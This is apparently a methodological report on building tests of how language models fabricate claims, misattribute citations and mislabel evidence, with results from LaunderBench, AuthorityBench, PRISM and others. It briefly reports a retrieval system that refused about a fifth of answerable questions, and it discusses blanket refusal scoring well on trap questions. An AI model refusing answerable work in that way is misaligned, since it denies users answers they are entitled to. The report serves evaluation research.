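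Even a correct label has limits, as Akselrad and Proctor acknowledge in describing what they call the gullibility problem. By the 1970s, cigarette makers had begun to realise that their internal documents might become public, and they told staff to write guardedly. When such a memo describes smoking as "an adult custom only", INDRA may treat the claim as sincere. The label is correct because the claim comes from the memo, but the memo was written partly with the public in mind. A reader has to know who wrote it and why to recognise this.

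### First-hand or relayed

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice that several sources are repeating one another. In the paper, a report is first-hand if its source directly established the fact, and relayed if it passed through at least one source that did not.

"Anna told me" fits both definitions, because Anna may have seen the event or only heard about it. An early version of the instructions missed this and counted anything from a specific named person as first-hand. Models seemed to make many errors, but they were following that definition.

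With the corrected definition, twelve models read chains of up to six steps, in which a witness tells a second source, who tells a third, and so on. The models then had to identify how each source knew the information. Four made no mistakes. GPT-4o mini called 41 of 60 relayed reports first-hand, even when a list showed who had told whom.

#### The scenarios

The main evaluation tests whether models use this information when they answer ordinary questions. In one scenario, several web pages give 1204 as the founding date of a town called Veramoor, but all of them ultimately rely on one anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o mini called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to a single anonymous guess.

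Veramoor and everything else in the scenarios are invented, so models can't answer from memory. The 100 weak-origin scenarios cover 20 subject areas, and each scenario has five pages. In some, the pages form a chain of citations back to the origin. In others, every page cites the origin directly, or two chains look independent but start from the same origin.

Ninety-six of the scenarios have a matched control that makes the same claim but has at least two independent primary records behind it. Without controls, a model whose answers cast doubt on every claim would get a perfect score. Each scenario also has a version with an editor's note warning that the figure is unverified.

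Claude Opus wrote the scenarios, and a program set the links between pages. GPT-5.5 then checked that it had no prior knowledge of the claim and that the origin was weak. About 40% of first drafts failed these checks. Opus and GPT-5.5 were also among the models tested, so the test could have favoured them. However, the commercial models stayed in the same high or low group when other companies' models wrote the scenarios.

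Jiao and colleagues use four measures:

- **Source-type accuracy** is the share of sources in the witness chains that the model labels correctly.
- **The over-attribution rate** is the share of relayed reports that it labels first-hand.
- **The laundering rate** is the share of weak-origin scenarios in which the answer presents the claim as established fact.
- **Discrimination** is the share of controls that the model treats as established minus the share of matching weak-origin scenarios that it treats the same way. A model that believes everything scores 0, and so does one that believes nothing.

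A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, decided whether each answer presented the claim as established. Stronger judges agreed with about 98% of its decisions.

#### Results for twelve models

Jiao and colleagues collected the answers in the summer of 2026, with the pages supplied and no web search. The last two columns come from a separate test with 100 scenario pairs, explained below.

| Model | Laundering rate (of 100) | Controls accepted (of 96) | Discrimination | Neutral pages, one origin: accepted (of 100) | Neutral pages, two origins: accepted (of 100) |
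|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 100% | 0.03 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 100% | 0.24 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 0.27 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 0.28 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 0.38 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 0.43 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 0.71 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 0.95 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 0.98 | 68 | 75 |
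| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 0.96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 0.79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0.92 | 0 | 50 |

Seven models presented between 29% and 96% of the weakly sourced claims as established, while the other five did so at most 5% of the time and still accepted most of the controls. Sonnet's 79% acceptance rate on the controls partly reflects the test itself. In 13 controls, it objected to the pages' placeholder web addresses, and with a more neutral prompt it accepted 94 of the 96. When a page carried the editor's note, no model presented more than 4% of the claims as established, so the models could act on a warning, but many didn't identify the weak sourcing without one.

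A model can have a low laundering rate without following the links, because it may have noticed that the forum post admits to guessing. To test for this, the neutral pages are all written in the same plain style. The two versions of each scenario differ only in two citations, which determine whether the pages share one origin or have two. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus treated the versions very differently. Haiku laundered 2% of the original scenarios but accepted 68 of the 100 single-origin neutral ones, so it would probably accept a weak source that sounds confident.

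The laundering rate covers more than mislabelled evidence, because it also includes answers that state the claim as fact without mentioning the evidence. Among the six models with the highest rates, 79% of the answers that called a claim established also cited agreement between several sources. Those answers mislabel the evidence, because there was only one source, while the rest have no label to grade.

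#### A correct label that the answer ignores

When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it labelled 97 of the 100 weak-origin scenarios as weak or circular. They then had it write an answer from its own summary, without the pages, as happens when one AI agent passes its findings to another. The answer called the claim established in 76 of 100 cases. Attaching the model's own label to the summary cut this to 3 cases.

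| Model | Weak origins labelled correctly | Called established: own summary | Called established: own summary and label | Called established: Opus's summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o described 72 of the 100 claims as established even when it had all five pages, so the summary is only part of the problem. It could identify a weak origin when asked, but it mostly didn't apply that judgement when writing an answer.

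The usefulness of an attached label depends on the model that produced it. With Opus's labels, the four models accepted none of the weak claims and all of the controls. When Jiao and colleagues used a weaker labeller, it wrongly described 41 of the weak scenarios as independently sourced, and the four models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers on those scenarios.

Other studies have found similar gaps between judging evidence and using it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models proposed answers to logic problems. Models that rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. In a much smaller test, *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* asked four models to apply a quality checklist to two articles of the wrong study type. All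 four flagged the mismatch, but only Grok rejected the checklist as inapplicable, while the other three filled it in.

A tester should therefore grade the labels in finished answers, not the labels a model gives when asked for them. GPT-4o would score 97% on a quiz on which claims have weak origins, but a user would still read in its answers that most of those claims were established.

LaunderBench can't show how common this problem is on the real web because its scenarios are fictional. Every page in it also shows which other pages it cites, while real pages often copy without a link. A model or a grader then has to infer the copying from dates and similar wording. If that evidence is missing too, they may not be able to tell from the text alone whether five reports are independent.

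### Trial or observational, reviewed or retracted

A paper's methods section normally establishes what type of study it reports, and its abstract is a less reliable guide. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) applied a trained classifier to the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts and found that 31.0% contained a causal claim, such as that something "increases" or "leads to" an outcome. A model that guesses the design from such wording could easily mistake an observational study for a trial.

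Database tags are quicker to check but depend on conventions. Under the priority rule in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, a paper tagged "multicenter study" counts as observational unless it also has a higher-ranked tag, such as one for a trial. The "multicenter" tag means only that the study took place at more than one site, so a multicentre trial without its trial tag would be misclassified as observational, and a model that classified it correctly would lose a point.

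A study's publication status can also change. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a literature survey, had to relabel several preprints as published while it was being written, and it notes that many authors never link a preprint to its reviewed version. The label "not peer-reviewed" can become wrong within months, so the reference label needs a date. PubMed's publication types also help with retractions, and *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) used them to label a test set of 12,192 biomedical articles as retracted or not.

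Few tests directly measure whether models get these labels right, and most of them ask a model to classify a study rather than describe it in an ordinary answer. *StudyTypeTeller* (Doneva, de Viragh and colleagues, 2025), the most direct of these tests, used a set of 2,645 neuroscience abstracts with 14 study types, including several kinds of trial. Two people independently labelled 2,000 randomly chosen records, and the team added more examples of the rare types. Without web search, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had F1 scores of about 0.6 on held-out abstracts. Much smaller BERT models trained on part of the same set scored above 0.8. Both GPT models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

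*The FAIR database*, a catalogue of public health research, also relies on trained classifiers. Its classifier for randomised trials found 95.0% of them, but 11.1% of the records it labelled as randomised trials were something else.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three open models offline. They rarely identified retracted articles, even in high-profile cases, but they also rarely called a sound article retracted. Web search could help by letting a model look for the retraction notice. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four models answered questions about 24 papers on a virus and breast cancer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Two Gemini 2.5 models were more lenient, and often judged that papers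 met criteria for causation when the experts thought they did not.

### Upgrading and downgrading

In both the retraction and Gemini results, most of the models' errors made the evidence look better than it was. An upgrading error is a label that makes evidence sound stronger than it is, and a downgrading error makes it sound weaker. To tell them apart, a tester needs a ranking of types of evidence. *Med-R²* (2025), a medical question-answering system, uses a common one that places randomised trials above cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. Case-control studies, which compare people with and without a disease, come next, with individual case reports and expert opinion at the bottom.

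Other wrong labels can also be upgrades, such as calling a relayed report first-hand, presenting an inference as a quotation, or presenting a remembered fact as something from the documents. Some wrong labels are neither upgrades nor downgrades, such as confusing an animal study with a laboratory study of cells, and a tester can count those separately.

In an invented example, a model describes 100 findings from observational studies and 100 from trials:

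| | Called a trial | Called observational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational findings | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Trial findings | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The model gets 25 of the 200 labels wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. It upgrades 20% of observational findings but downgrades only 5% of trial findings, so upgrading is four times as common, which the overall error rate doesn't show.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of studies. If the same model described 900 observational findings and 100 trial findings, it would make 180 upgrades and 5 downgrades, for an error rate of 18.5%. With 100 observational findings and 900 trial findings, it would make 20 upgrades and 45 downgrades, for an error rate of 6.5%. The 20% upgrade rate and 5% downgrade rate are more useful to report than the total because they are the same in both cases.

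Real results can hide one-sided errors in the same way. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on whether 150 published trials had adequately reported each item on a standard checklist. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 80.6% of the items correctly. But about 70% of the items were adequately reported, and the models tended to mark all items that way. No model had an F1 above 38.5% for the inadequately reported items.

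Judges can also miss it when a claim is strengthened without better evidence. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) made claims more forceful, left the cited evidence unchanged, and checked whether judges' scores for the two versions were consistent with the change. With a standard prompt, judges failed on 47.2% of comparisons. Telling them to consider how strong a claim the evidence warranted reduced this to 24.5%, which is still high for a grader.

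The harm from mislabelling evidence depends on the finding as well as the direction of the error, so no single weighting of the two errors suits every item. Upgrading usually seems worse, because it gives people unearned confidence in a treatment. But if a trial finds that a drug causes heart attacks and an answer calls the trial an observational study, a doctor might dismiss a warning that deserved attention.

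The choice of weight can also change which model ranks first. Suppose a second invented model, tested on the same 200 findings, makes 8 upgrades and 24 downgrades. With equal weights, the first model is better because it has 25 errors and the second has 32. If an upgrade counts double, the first model's total is 45 and the second's is 40, so the order reverses. The two would tie if an upgrade counted about 1.6 times as much as a downgrade.

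*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) addresses a similar imbalance between types of error in testing models that select papers for literature reviews. It recommends that researchers publish the full table of right and wrong decisions and show results under several weights, which would work here too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) already counts summaries that broaden a finding separately from those that narrow it. Reporting upgrades and downgrades separately lets readers apply their own weights, whereas a single error rate weights them equally.

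## Designing test items that keep the errors apart

A grader can separate fabricated claims, citation errors and wrong labels only if the test item records what counts as correct for each. With only a reference answer, such as "The drug lowers blood pressure, and its users have fewer strokes", the grader could catch the kidney claim in the drug example but couldn't check whether the model cited the right document or described the study correctly.

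### The item record

The two tables below give a complete record for that example. Like the drug, every detail is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What does the drug do? |
| Task | Answering from supplied documents, without web search |
| Source files | Document A, published March 2021; Document B, published June 2023; copies of both saved on 1 December 2026 |
| Reference evidence | A and B together, and nothing else |
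| Is abstention right? | No, because the documents answer the question |

| Reference claim | Acceptable citation | Correct provenance label |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fell by 8 mmHg | A | Randomised trial |
| Users had fewer strokes | B | Observational study |
| Users had fewer hospital stays | B | Observational study |

The record has to name the reference evidence because the kidney claim counts as fabricated only if that evidence is limited to A and B.

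*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) keeps a similar record for each of 100 questions about Korean regional policy reports. The record holds a reference answer, the points a complete answer must cover, acceptable variants, a tolerance for numbers, and the passages that support the answer. Ten questions are unanswerable, and each has a note on how the team searched the reports for an answer. The systems under test receive only the question. A digital fingerprint of each file reveals any later change to the questions or the reports.

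The list of reference claims will never be complete, so a grader should check unlisted claims against the full documents. Khoeurn and colleagues audited 195 claims from 20 answers, chosen from cases where their system had been more thorough than a simpler one. The listed passages supported only 24% of the claims, while other passages the system retrieved supported 55%. A grader who relied on the list would have marked more than half of the claims as fabricated even though the reports supported them.

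### Three verdicts in a fixed order

1. Decide whether the response answers, abstains, or does some of both.
2. Split the answer into claims, and set aside the citations and provenance labels.
3. **Claim verdict.** Decide whether the reference evidence supports the claim.
4. **Citation verdict.** For each citation, decide whether the work exists and whether it supports the claim. If there is no citation, record that.
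5. **Label verdict.** Compare the label with the source that supports the claim. If there is no label, record that. If no source supports the claim, record "not gradable".

Graders have to judge the claim before the citation and the evidence label, because a citation is misattributed only if the claim is correct, and a label can be checked only if some evidence supports the claim.

The tester should store all three verdicts. If a report needs exactly one class per claim, a script can assign the first that applies: fabricated claim, non-existent reference, misattributed citation, mislabelled provenance, no error. This order puts the errors that need the largest repair first.

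However, counting each claim under only one error class hides errors. Suppose a model makes ten correct claims but cites the wrong study and mislabels the evidence for each. The count shows ten misattributed citations and no mislabelled provenance. If the developer then fixes the citations, the count shows ten cases of mislabelled provenance, although no label has changed. An invented reference attached to a fabricated claim is also left out of the count. Rates for each error should therefore come from the stored verdicts.

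The rules also have to settle cases on which careful graders would otherwise differ. These invented sentences all answer the drug question.

| Sentence | Claim verdict | Citation verdict | Label verdict | Exclusive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg (A). | Unsupported | A does not support it | No label | Fabricated claim |
| Users had fewer strokes. | Supported | No citation | No label | No error |
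| Users had fewer strokes (A, B). | Supported | B supports it, A does not | No label | Misattributed citation |
| In a randomised trial, users had fewer strokes (A). | Supported | A does not support it | Wrong | Misattributed citation |

A claim can be partly true. Suppose a model writes that a drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg, when the actual drop was 8 mmHg. A grader could split the sentence into a correct claim, "the drug lowered blood pressure", and an incorrect one, "by 12 mmHg". But then the model would also get credit for a correct claim every time it gave a wrong number. It is better to split a sentence only where it joins separate facts, and to keep a number with the thing it measures.

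A true claim with no citation is not a citation error. If the task requires citations, the tester should separately report the share of claims that lack one.

If an answer cites both A and B for the stroke claim but only B supports it, a reader will waste time looking for the claim in A. The grader records one correct citation and one misattributed one. The exclusive class describes the whole claim, so it can't show that one of the citations was correct.

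The label in the last sentence fits the cited source, since document A is a randomised trial, but it is still wrong because the evidence for fewer strokes is observational. The wrong label and the wrong citation count as two errors because changing the citation to B would leave the words "randomised trial" in place, and removing those words would leave the wrong citation. Since the label is judged against the supporting evidence, "in an observational study, users had fewer strokes (A)" has a correct label but a misattributed citation.

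### Changing one thing at a time

If a model gets the drug item wrong, the tester may not know what in the documents led to the error. Invented variations of the item can help, because each changes one fact in the documents and therefore one kind of entry in the record.

| Change to the documents | Change to the record | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| B no longer reports strokes | The stroke claim becomes unsupported | Fabricated claim, if the model still makes it |
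| The stroke result moves from B to a new observational study, C | The acceptable citation becomes C | Misattributed citation, if the model still cites B |
| In B, chance now decides who gets the drug | The correct label for B's findings becomes "randomised trial" | Mislabelled provenance, if the model still calls B observational |

The tester needs both the original and the altered version, because a model that calls every study a randomised trial would pass the third test by luck. The rest of each document also has to fit the change. If B now describes a randomised trial but still warns that healthier people may have chosen the drug, the tester has added a contradiction as well as changing the design. LaunderBench used this approach for its neutral pages, which differed only in two citations.

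A crossed design varies two things and tests every combination. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, June 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, AuthorityBench, which attaches either a real or a fabricated citation to true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The claims also appear without a citation, as a baseline. The benchmark has 220,564 prompts in 40 wordings. Three small models answered all of them and four larger ones answered a balanced subset of 15,000, with no web search reported. The hallucination rate is the share of responses, excluding refusals, that a judge marked as hallucinated. For a true claim, a hallucination typically means the model denied a correct fact.

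Fabricated citations made all seven models do worse on true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini's error rate on these claims was 17.6% without a citation, about 33.2% with a real one and 37.3% with a fabricated one. Most of that 20-point rise came from adding a citation, whether real or fabricated, but without the real-citation condition all of it would have looked like an effect of fabrication.

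The pattern was different for false claims, where fabricated citations lowered the rate for three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 6.5 points), and raised it for three others by up to 4.6 points. FalseCite, an earlier benchmark, used only false claims, so it could not have found the effect on true ones. The citation's format also changed the rate by 4 to 17 points, depending on the model, so in a test with a single format, an effect of the format could easily look like an effect of the citation itself.

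AuthorityBench puts misattributed citations in the same condition as genuine ones. Its general-knowledge claims come from Wikipedia and have no academic citations, so Khurana and colleagues gave them the details of real publications from the other subjects, which don't support the claims. The models also did worst on general knowledge, so the harm from accurate citations may be smaller than the 33.2% suggests.

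#### What a model writes and how it reacts

AuthorityBench puts the citations in the prompt, so it measures how models react to citations, not how often they invent their own. A model could write correct references and still be misled by a user's bad one, or the reverse. The drug item tests what a model writes. It would test the model's reaction instead if the user asked, "Since Document A found fewer strokes, should everyone take the drug?" The record would then need two more entries, for the planted error and the correction a good answer makes. Results from the two kinds of test belong in separate columns.

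If a citation can lead a model to deny a true claim, it may also sway a model acting as a judge. This is a good reason to hide the citations from the judge while it assesses the claim.

#### Separating causes

In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to build items that a model can fail for only one reason. They sort their 9,448 items into four groups by the type of error each is meant to test: wrong or outdated knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning, and failure to follow instructions. The reasoning items, for example, contain all the facts the model needs, so a gap in its memory shouldn't cause a wrong answer.

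The team started with 33,334 candidate items. A language model sorted them into the four groups and scored each from 1 to 10 for factual support, clarity, and "discriminability", or how clearly it targeted a single kind of failure. Items had to score above 7 on all three. Eighty experts then reviewed the remaining 14,582 and kept 65% of them. Among other things, they checked whether each item's main difficulty came from its labelled cause.

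The table gives results, published in July 2026, for three of the 24 models. No web search was reported. Each rate is 100 minus the average score over the tasks in that group.

| Model | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% |

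The test items separate the causes of error only partially. Models that ranked well on the wrong-knowledge items also tended to rank well on the reasoning items (a correlation of 0.68), though much less so on the instruction items (0.26). Better models may just be better at several things, so this doesn't prove that the items mix the causes. In a more informative experiment, extra training on reasoning lowered a small Llama model's error rate on mathematics from 95.0% to 89.1%, but raised its rate for wrong knowledge from 43.2% to 67.0%. The two rates would probably not have moved in opposite directions if both groups of items measured the same weakness.

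PRISM sorts errors by cause rather than by type. A model that lacks a fact might invent it, cite the wrong source for it or abstain. PRISM also counts an answer that breaks a word limit as a hallucination, even if every claim in it is correct. A tester who wants to know both what went wrong and why could use items like PRISM's and still record the three verdicts.

### Trap questions

A trap question has no correct answer of the kind it asks for. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) uses traps to test whether models invent articles of law. The benchmark has 120 questions, each in Arabic and English, split equally between the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL). For each law, 24 questions ask which article governs a subject, 18 ask whether a named article governs a given subject, and 18 are traps.

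Some trap questions ask which article of the Saudi law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. No article does, because the deadline is in separate regulations. Another asks about Article 32, which an amendment repealed, so any current content a model attributes to it is wrong. The prompt always offers the option "no such article/unsure". Without it, a tester couldn't tell whether a model made up an article because it was wrong about the law or because the format required a number.

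Alrajeh tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B in July 2026, without web search. Limits on free accounts cut the planned 720 responses to 372, of which only 55 came from Gemini.

| | GDPR | PDPL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct article named, direct questions (range over models) | 94–100% | 7–40% |
| Correct abstention on traps (118 responses, all models) | 89.3% | 50.0% |

The language of the question made little difference. The traps about deadlines had the highest fabrication rate, at six of nine responses (66.7%), and models fell for the repealed article in two of four. These counts are too small to compare models, but they show that the traps work.

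Two features of the design make the errors hard to separate. First, a single option combines "no such article", which is a claim about the law, with "unsure", which is an abstention. On a trap question, a model that would correctly answer "no such article" and one that would abstain can both get full marks by choosing this option. Separate options would distinguish them. Second, the article number is the whole answer to a direct question, so a wrong number is both a false claim and a bad reference. If the question asked for the rule and the article that contains it, a grader could judge each separately. The benchmark does distinguish real but wrong articles from numbers that don't exist in the law, which is close to the distinction between misattributed citations and non-existent references.

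Traps can also differ in why they have no answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, distinguish questions that break a formal rule, such as dividing by zero, from questions that the supplied evidence doesn't settle and questions that assume something false. The best replies are, respectively, to explain that no answer exists, to report that the evidence is missing, and to correct the assumption. A plain "I don't know" works well only when the evidence is missing. The abstention entry in the record should therefore give the reason as well as "yes" or "no".

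### Controls for blanket refusal

Trap questions, such as HalluLens's questions about invented species, give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. The SelfAware test has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 similar answerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses this test but reports only the refusal rate on the unanswerable questions, which can't distinguish good judgement from constant refusal.

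Matched controls are answerable questions that resemble the traps. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) pairs 594 unanswerable questions with 594 answerable ones on similar subjects and of similar length, so that a model can't identify the traps by their style. Du and Hu match the pairs in one of their sets more closely, by asking both questions about the same paragraph. Alrajeh's yes-or-no questions include controls for false assumptions. Models accepted a wrong article in 19.2% of 52 responses, but they confirmed the right one only 57.7% of the time, so they also withheld confirmation from correct articles. For weak sources, LaunderBench used controls with independent records.

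In an example of what controls can reveal, Khoeurn and colleagues compared MARO, which uses several language-model agents, with a simple system that retrieves eight passages and writes an answer. Both ran on Qwen3-14B and searched only the policy reports. A script sorted the responses into refusals, answers, and hedges, in which the system states that evidence is missing but offers related information. The table gives the range over three runs in autumn 2026.

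| System | 10 unanswerable: refused | Hedged | Answered | 90 answerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARO | 0 | 7–9 | 1–3 | 0 |
| Simple retrieval | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18–19 |

The simple system refused every unanswerable question, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. In about half of these wrong refusals, it had retrieved at least one of the passages that supported the answer. An average over all 100 questions would hide this trade-off, so a report should give the two refusal rates separately.

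Hedged answers need their own scoring rule, because counting them as abstentions makes MARO look cautious and counting them as answers makes it look reckless. The simplest solution is to record the hedge and then grade any claims in the answer as usual.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable. This division is awkward for very hard mathematics problems, which have answers, but a model that can't find them is right to admit that. For such items, the record could mark abstention as "acceptable", so that it scores less than a correct answer but doesn't count as an error.

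### Choosing the items

Different tasks need separate sets of items because they allow different errors. A closed-book question that doesn't ask for references may produce no citation errors, while a research task with web search can produce all three kinds of error. Within each task, the tester should decide in advance how many items to take from each subject and question type. Khoeurn and colleagues used 100 questions, with 20 from each of five subjects. By type, these were 30 from each of three answerable types and the ten unanswerable ones. They note that this balance doesn't reflect how often real users ask such questions. An overall error rate would therefore apply only to the test set, unless the tester reweights the groups to match actual use. The number of items needed depends mainly on how rare the errors are.

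The tester also has to decide whether to collect natural errors or plant artificial ones. VeriCite's annotators planted errors, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) argues for doing so because natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, differ between models, and cost a lot to annotate.

Planted errors can leave traces in the wording of an answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested hallucination detectors on six datasets, four of which showed the model a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the wording scored 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, without using any information from inside the model. On answers that models had written freely, the same method did no better than chance. A detector that scores high on HaluEval may therefore have learned to recognise the wording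 of planted errors rather than false statements.

Planted errors can still be useful. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector found all 20 genuine errors, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%, which would mean roughly 250 false alarms.

Whether to plant errors or collect ones that models make themselves depends on what the tester wants to measure. Planted errors suit tests of graders, because the right verdict is known. They can't show how often a model makes errors, because the tester chose how many to plant. *OptArgus* (2026), which checks mathematical models written by AI, uses both kinds. It plants errors in copies of verified solutions to 484 problems, and also collects 6,292 solutions that 13 language models wrote for the same problems. A detector that does well on the planted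 errors but badly on the language models' own has probably learned patterns in how the tester plants errors.

### A pilot with two annotators

Before finalizing the test set, two people should independently grade the same sample of real answers using the written rules. If they often disagree, the rules are unclear or the items are ambiguous, and a judge will have the same trouble. Mistakes in human labels also carry over to the tools built and tested with them. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, released deliberately faulty sets of labels alongside their carefully annotated ones, and found that the faults made detectors perform worse.

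The share of verdicts on which two people agree can be misleading, because they will often agree by chance if most claims are correct. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented pilot, Ana and Ben each grade 100 claims.

| | Ben: supported | Ben: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: supported | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Ana: unsupported | 4 | 10 | 14 |
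| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Ana and Ben agree on 90 of 100 claims, so observed agreement is 0.90. Ana marks 86% as supported and Ben 84%. If they gave verdicts at random at those rates, both would choose "supported" 0.86 × 0.84 = 72.2% of the time and "unsupported" 0.14 × 0.16 = 2.2% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.745, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

If errors had been more common, and the annotators had agreed that 45 claims were supported and 45 were unsupported but disagreed on the same ten, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. A report should therefore print the full table as well as kappa, separately for the claim, citation and label verdicts. Annotators may agree well on whether a work exists but poorly on whether a sentence is an inference, and a combined figure would not show this difference.

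The formula also helps check published figures. Khurana and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 and agreement of 90.7% for 1,500 outputs labelled as hallucinated or not. With only two labels, 90.7% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.82, so the two numbers probably describe different comparisons.

Ana and Ben should also split the answers into claims independently. When Khoeurn and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck their 195 audited claims, it agreed on 178 of them (a kappa of 0.86), but it worked from the first grader's list of claims, so we don't know whether a second person would have found 195 claims or 250. This matters because the way an answer is split determines the denominator of the score, as Belikova and Rykov point out in *Mycelium* (2026).

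After calculating kappa, the annotators can discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rules and grade a fresh sample. Regrading the old one would mostly test whether they remember the discussion. Some testers drop disputed items. SelfAware kept only the unanswerable questions on which three annotators all agreed, which left 1,032 of 2,858 candidates. This gives clean labels but can make a test easier than real use, where borderline cases are common. A tester can instead fix badly worded items and keep truly borderline ones, recording both verdicts.

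## Grading answers and correcting for judge error

A test of ten models can easily produce tens of thousands of claims, far more than two people can grade, so a judge has to grade most of them. The judge makes mistakes, so a model's error rate calculated directly from the judge's verdicts can be several times too high. If people grade some of the same claims, called the calibration sample, the tester can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the model's error rate.

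### Where grading fails

Judges usually extract the claims from an answer, retrieve evidence for each claim, and then give a verdict. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) built a system that follows these steps to check reviewers' statements about scientific papers against the papers themselves.

For the first step, they compared several extractors with a reference list of claims. Qwen3-4B, the small model they chose, found 59% of the listed claims, while o4-mini found 82%. Gemma produced 2,464 claims and Qwen3-4B only 923, so the choice of extractor can more than double the denominator of an error rate. They chose the small model because it was cheap and because they consider a missed claim less harmful than a badly worded one. That makes sense for testing verdicts, which was their purpose, but it is riskier for measuring error rates, because wrong claims may be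 easier to miss than correct ones.

In a hypothetical example, a set of answers contains 100 claims, ten of them wrong. The extractor misses 30 claims, including six of the wrong ones. Even a perfect judge would report four errors in 70 claims, or 5.7% instead of 10%. A calibration sample drawn from the extracted claims can't reveal the missed errors, so people also need to extract the claims from some answers by hand.

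To study the other two steps, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues took 500 claims directly from the papers. The papers supported every claim, so any other verdict was a mistake. They inspected 150 mistakes, 30 from each of five judges:

- In 83 cases (55.3%), the judge had the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage didn't repeat a small detail, such as an exact count.
- In 54 cases (36.0%), the search had missed the supporting passage, so the judge was right that its evidence didn't contain the claim.
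- In 13 cases (8.7%), the system couldn't read a verdict from the judge's output.

Overly strict rules and poor retrieval together caused 91.3% of the mistakes. A tester can relax the rules to reduce the first kind of error, improve the search to reduce the second, and rerun the judge to address the third kind of error. However, the audit contained no wrong claims, so it could only measure false alarms, not how often these judges miss real errors.

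The retrieval method alone made a large difference. o4-mini accepted 81.8% of the supported claims with a keyword search, and 90.4% with a search by meaning followed by a second model that reordered the passages. These figures are the judge's specificity on this set, so the better search nearly halved its false alarm rate, from 18.2% to 9.6%. o4-mini accepted 86.6% when given the whole paper, fewer than with the better search even though it had more text.

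The judge and the human graders also have to use the same evidence. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues labelled 800 claims by reviewers twice, once from the authors' replies and once from the paper, and the two labels matched for only 22% of the claims. If people grade a calibration sample from one kind of evidence and the judge uses another, much of their disagreement will come from the difference in evidence rather than from judge error.

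#### Similarity is not truth

A verdict also depends on what the judge counts as an error. Many tests compare a model's answer with a short reference answer, which measures similarity to the reference rather than truth. If the reference is "Paris", a judge that counts any added detail as an error would mark "Paris, on the Seine" wrong, even though the detail is true.

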